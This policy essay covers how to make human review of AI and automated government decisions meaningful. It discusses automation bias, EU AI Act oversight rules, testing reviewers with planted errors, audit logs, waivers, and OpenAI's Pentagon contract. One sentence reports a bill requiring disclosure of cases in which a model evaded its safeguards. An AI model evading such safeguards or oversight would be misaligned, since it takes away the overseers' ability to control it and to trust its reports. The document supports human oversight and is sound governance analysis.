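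Those rules should account for what depends on the computer. Disconnecting the machine that controls a hospital's ventilators may be irreversible, unlike disconnecting an office laptop. The rules should also account for how many computers are disconnected at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the machines needed repair by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A defensive program that can disconnect every computer at once could cause similar damage.

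A workable rule might let the software isolate up to 20 ordinary computers at once, require approval before it isolates any machine on a critical list, and reconnect each computer after two hours unless an analyst confirms the threat. The time limit is useful because computers don't stay isolated when analysts fall behind, but an organisation facing a serious attack would need enough analysts to confirm the real threats within two hours. Striking back at the attacker's computers should require prior approval, since the attacker may have taken them over from an innocent third party.

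The same approach can suit a bank that blocks a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, but it is much less suitable for decisions that harm someone's income. Suspended Uber drivers, for example, earned nothing through the app while they waited, even though Uber could have called the suspensions reversible.

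## Designing, testing and enforcing the review

Outside combat and network defence, an agency usually has days or weeks before a decision must take effect. Whoever drafts the rule can use that time to require a better review, but most improvements need staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after workforce cuts. A rule should therefore require only measures that improve the review enough to justify the staff time they take.

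### Six ways to strengthen a review

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in various meals, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

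Making a decision before seeing an AI's advice makes people more independent of the advice but not necessarily better at judging it. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Recording a provisional finding first did not lengthen the radiologists' work, but those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The step therefore suits weak software better than accurate software. It also leaves a record of what the official thought without the software, so an inspector can count how often officials changed their minds after seeing the output.

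A rule can also set a minimum review time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that extra time reduced the influence of an AI's suggestion. But a timer proves only that the case stayed on the screen, since an official can do other work until it runs out. A cap on cases per day is harder to evade. An average of 12 minutes per case over a six-hour day would give a cap of 30 cases, and the official could still spend 5 minutes on an easy case and 40 on a hard one.

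Reviewers often don't work independently. If they did, two who each catch half of all errors would together catch three-quarters. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with people working alone in a flight simulation. The pairs were just as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction, or to miss an event that the automation had not flagged. A second reviewer should at least decide without seeing the first one's answer.

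The officers who left the Minab school on the target list needed evidence from outside their database. A rule can require reviewers to name a source the system did not use, such as an employer's payslip or a recent photograph. Experiments offer little guidance on how well this works.

Many systems ask for a written reason only when an official overrides the output, which makes approval the easier choice. Asking for a reason for approvals too removes that difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that volunteers made fewer errors from following automation when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A written reason is a weaker kind of accountability, since an official can paste a standard paragraph or have a language model write one. Requiring officials to include one relevant fact from the file that is missing from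 the system's summary helps, because an auditor can look it up.

Finally, the agency can delay a decision's effect until the person has had a chance to respond. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped a person's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let officials stop disability payments before a hearing. It weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. Those considerations are still a good guide. For example, delaying a cut of $300 a fortnight by two weeks costs the government at most $300.

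The table shows the estimated staff each measure would need at the benefits agency, where 400 reviewers handle 12,000 proposed adverse decisions a day, spending 12 minutes on each.

| Measure | Assumed extra work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | None | 400 |
| Cap of 30 cases a day | None | 400 |
| Second reviewer for every case | 12 minutes per case | 800 |
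| Second reviewer for the gravest tenth | 12 minutes on 1,200 cases | 440 |
| Independent source of evidence | 5 minutes per case | 567 |
| Written reasons for approvals | 2 minutes per case | 467 |
| Delaying the effect by two weeks | Reading any replies | 400 or somewhat more |

For benefit cuts, the delay is probably the best value because it needs few extra staff and the person affected may supply evidence missing from the records.

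### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The fullest legal specification of human review is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2027. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
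- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the articles cover most of the checklist for meaningful human involvement, but neither sets a review time or a catch rate. The benefits agency could give its 20 reviewers a course, a manual and an override button, leave them 36 seconds per case, and claim to comply. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a decision effectively in 36 seconds. That argument should succeed, but the regulator would have to make it case by case. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also only a modest safeguard, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course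 on using AI critically and still did worse after receiving wrong advice.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify both people. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

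Two people can also confirm the same mistake. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a still from a shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo. Before the arrest, police showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. The contractor had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They now need independent evidence, which is a better safeguard than a second person looking at the same picture.

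The US government's general rules on AI have no two-person requirement. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes Mobile Fortify, an app that Department of Homeland Security agents use to photograph people and compare the photos with a database. The app counts as high-impact, so OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires human oversight, but one agent can provide it.

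### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An agency can follow all this advice and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It can find out by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. Airports already test their screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and undercover testers try to carry fake weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that DHS testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at American airports.

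A tester at the benefits agency could copy 100 closed cases, change the names, write a wrong recommendation for each and add them to the queue over a month. Each file must contain enough evidence to expose the mistake. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The software must discard any decisions on the test cases before they affect anyone.

Suppose reviewers correct 60 of the 100. Another 100 cases would give a slightly different result, so the estimate has a margin of error:

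1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and n is the number planted. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 50 and 70 percent. The margin would be about 19 points with 25 planted errors and about 5 with 400. If an agency's software produces 600 wrong outputs a day, reviewers who catch 50 to 70 percent of them still let 180 to 300 wrong decisions go out. A statute that sets a minimum catch rate should specify whether the estimate or the bottom of the range has to reach it.

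The test measures the office better than it measures any one reviewer, because with 400 reviewers and 100 planted errors, most reviewers will never see one. The result also depends on which errors the tester plants, since people notice a sum that doesn't add up more easily than a false statement in a fluent summary. The tester should copy the kinds of mistake found in earlier samples of finished cases. To test for a failure like the one in Minab, the tester has to put the mistake in the shared record and see whether anyone consults another source. The measured catch rate is probably too high, because no test can include errors that nobody has thought of.

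A reviewer who rejected every output would catch all 100 planted errors, so the agency must also measure how many correct outputs its reviewers override. It could, for example, ask a panel to decide a sample of overridden cases again.

Planted errors may also make reviewers better at finding errors. Wolfe and colleagues, whose volunteers had missed rare tools in pictures of luggage, reported in 2007 that short periods in which targets appeared often, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones afterwards. An army could plant errors in its target lists during peacetime exercises, when urgency is not a reason to skip the tests.

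### The signs of nominal review

If the review hasn't been tested, an inspector has to judge it from its records. Three patterns in the records suggest that reviewers are approving decisions without really examining them, but each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly every output | The system is accurate | The error rate in an independent sample |
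| The median review takes seconds | Most cases are simple, such as an unsigned form | Whether reviewers opened the file |
| Some staff never override | They had few cases, or easy ones | The number and type of their cases |

The last sign is much stronger evidence after many cases than after a few. Suppose the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases and a careful reviewer catches half of those errors, so she overrides one output in 200 on average. After 200 cases, the chance that she has overridden none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After 4,000 cases, it is practically zero.

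Long review times and frequent overrides do not prove that a review is good, either. An official may leave a file open over lunch, which makes the review look long. The professionals in the European hiring experiment rejected much of the software's advice and still passed on its bias. If a manager sets a target for overrides, staff can meet it by changing results at random.

Combinations of evidence are more persuasive than a single figure. An official who spends 40 seconds on every file, whether it has two pages or 60, has almost certainly not read the long ones. At Cigna, the average review time of 1.2 seconds was damning because former staff also said that doctors signed without opening the files.

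### Logs, registers and outside audits

An inspector can look for such combinations only if the agency keeps adequate logs. For each case, the log should contain the output as the reviewer saw it, the documents the reviewer opened, the time spent, the decision, the reasons and any later correction. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many benefit cases. Unemployed people in Michigan often learned of a fraud finding only when the state took their money, and lawsuits take years. Agencies should keep the logs until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

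American agencies may be able to delete some of this evidence much earlier. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether it does depends on the circumstances, including whether the agency relies on the material to make decisions. Agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as they have created the record that follows. Will (2026) adds in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the retention rules do not cover AI used for "personal convenience".

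Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether to refuse a claim and follows its answer. The exchange should count as a record because the official relied on it. But if the agency classes it as an intermediary record, the agency could delete it once the refusal letter exists, and nobody could reconstruct what the official saw. Rules that limit automated decisions should therefore set their own retention period for these exchanges.

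Public registers list the systems an agency uses. The Netherlands has a register of government algorithms, and public authorities across the EU will have to register their use of most high-risk systems, although the entries for policing and migration will not be public. Most registers describe the software but include little about the review. If they also gave the number of cases and reviewers, a journalist could work out the time available per case, as with Cigna. The override rate and the latest result with planted errors would be even more useful.

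Agencies and companies may not volunteer for outside audits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish an independent bias audit every year. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Someone other than the agency should therefore choose which systems to audit. The auditor also needs access to the logs and permission to plant errors.

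### The right to an explanation

People affected by a decision can also help enforce a limit if they can find out how the agency made the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of CK. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK's finances as too weak.

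The Court held that the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but the company may meet it by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that it would have accepted a customer with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that claims trade secrets has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. SCHUFA could therefore no longer withhold its factors and weights from OQ simply by calling them secret.

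That right applies to automated decisions under Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions people make based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Article 86 right depends on the rules for high-risk systems, so it may have little practical use until those rules apply.

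A refused applicant has to ask for an explanation under Article 86. An honest one would include whether an official had read the file, but it comes from the organisation whose review is in doubt. "An officer considered your case" could describe 20 minutes of work or two seconds. The applicant could not check how long the review took, though a regulator with access to the log could.

### Waivers and compliance under M-25-21

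US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 systems and had withdrawn or retired four. NASA said its single high-impact system had proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining systems. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither answered nor posted an update.

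Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records-management system. These changes may well be correct, since a general writing assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone. But unless an agency explains how its staff use the tool, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding its obligations.

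An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. The clearest example was the Department of Energy's waiver of the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That waiver was apparently unnecessary, because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact.

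DHS has since given itself a broader power through its AI directive, in force since September 2026, which lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Bowman objects that the officer needs no independent review, need not notify Congress or the public, and can grant a waiver without an end date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's practices should still bind the department, but this condition gives less protection to bans that exist only in the directive.

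Agencies need a way to grant exceptions, because a rigid rule could shut down a useful system over one missing document. Unlike DHS, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review. A drafter could also require a second office's agreement, publication and an expiry date without preventing urgent exceptions.

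### What outsiders can verify about OpenAI's contract

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, so in classified work the supplier's contract may be one of the few written limits. OpenAI enforces its red lines by supplying its models only through the cloud, running its own classifiers, using security-cleared staff and keeping the right to terminate the contract. The technical measures and the staff could help OpenAI notice a breach, but they give the public no way to check for one.

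Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that OpenAI still had to build some of the technical systems when the deal became public. OpenAI says the deal lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. For automated decisions, it could do that only if the Pentagon shared its logs of what officers read and did.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, a news organisation, obtained through a lawsuit. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February contains a "System Oversight" section, but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, although they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks. OpenAI therefore seems to have negotiated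 some form of oversight, but the public cannot read the terms.

The same amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with the armed forces, including in "warfighting support settings", to help government staff use the system. These engineers might notice misuse, but it would be awkward for them to report a command when their job is to make the system useful to it. OpenAI also promises safety researchers with security clearances. Their powers matter more, but are not public.

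Even the wording of the contract is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a request. A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. Both denials are specific and may be true. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date, and in the February amendment the text under the corresponding heading is blacked out.

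In its July principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI describes its contracts as allowing "no use of OpenAI technology for high-stakes automated decisions". That prohibition is broader than the one in the published clause. The blacked-out pages might contain an equally broad prohibition, but outsiders can't confirm it.

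Termination may be harder than OpenAI suggests. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* quotes Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert, who points out that a contractor usually cannot end a contract even if the government breaks it. Other transaction agreements, which are more flexible, can include broader rights. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's original 2025 deal as one of these, so OpenAI may have such rights. Using them would still take courage, since Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk stood until a federal judge overturned it in August.

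A supplier may also not know that anything is wrong. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know. OpenAI's cloud arrangement may give it a better view than Anthropic had, but only OpenAI and the department can inspect the technology to check. EFF argues that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

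A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require more reporting by companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report security incidents within 72 hours, certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports would go to the Pentagon and cover the companies' conduct, so they would do little to show whether the Pentagon itself keeps a limit. A cleared inspector who does not work for the company or the command could compare the oversight section with the logs and publish how many decisions were examined and how many broke the terms, without revealing any operation.

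### Who is answerable when the review fails

The person whose name is on the approval is the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They protect the system's makers by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and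 failure to guard against their growing complacency. Uber shared the fault with Vasquez because it gave drivers the tedious job of watching a machine and did little to keep them attentive.

Liability rules can encourage this. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues note that this gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. Drafters should avoid any clause under which adding a reviewer relieves the agency or supplier of responsibility.

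Tying responsibility to control is fairer. A reviewer who had the authority, competence, information and time for a proper check should answer for carelessness. If the daily quota made a proper check impossible, the manager who set it and the senior official who approved the staffing should answer instead. The supplier should answer for defects it knowingly concealed. The person harmed should not have to work out who was at fault, so the agency should pay compensation first and recover the money afterwards.

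Investigators can hold senior officials responsible if the records survive. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times over Robodebt. Few had faced any consequences while the scheme was running, when it would have helped the people receiving the debts.

Reviewers also need a way to avoid approving cases they cannot check. A rule can let them return a case undecided without being penalized, and require that the benefit still be paid or the target stay off the list until someone has reviewed the case properly. A shortage of reviewers then produces a backlog, which the agency's leaders have to explain.
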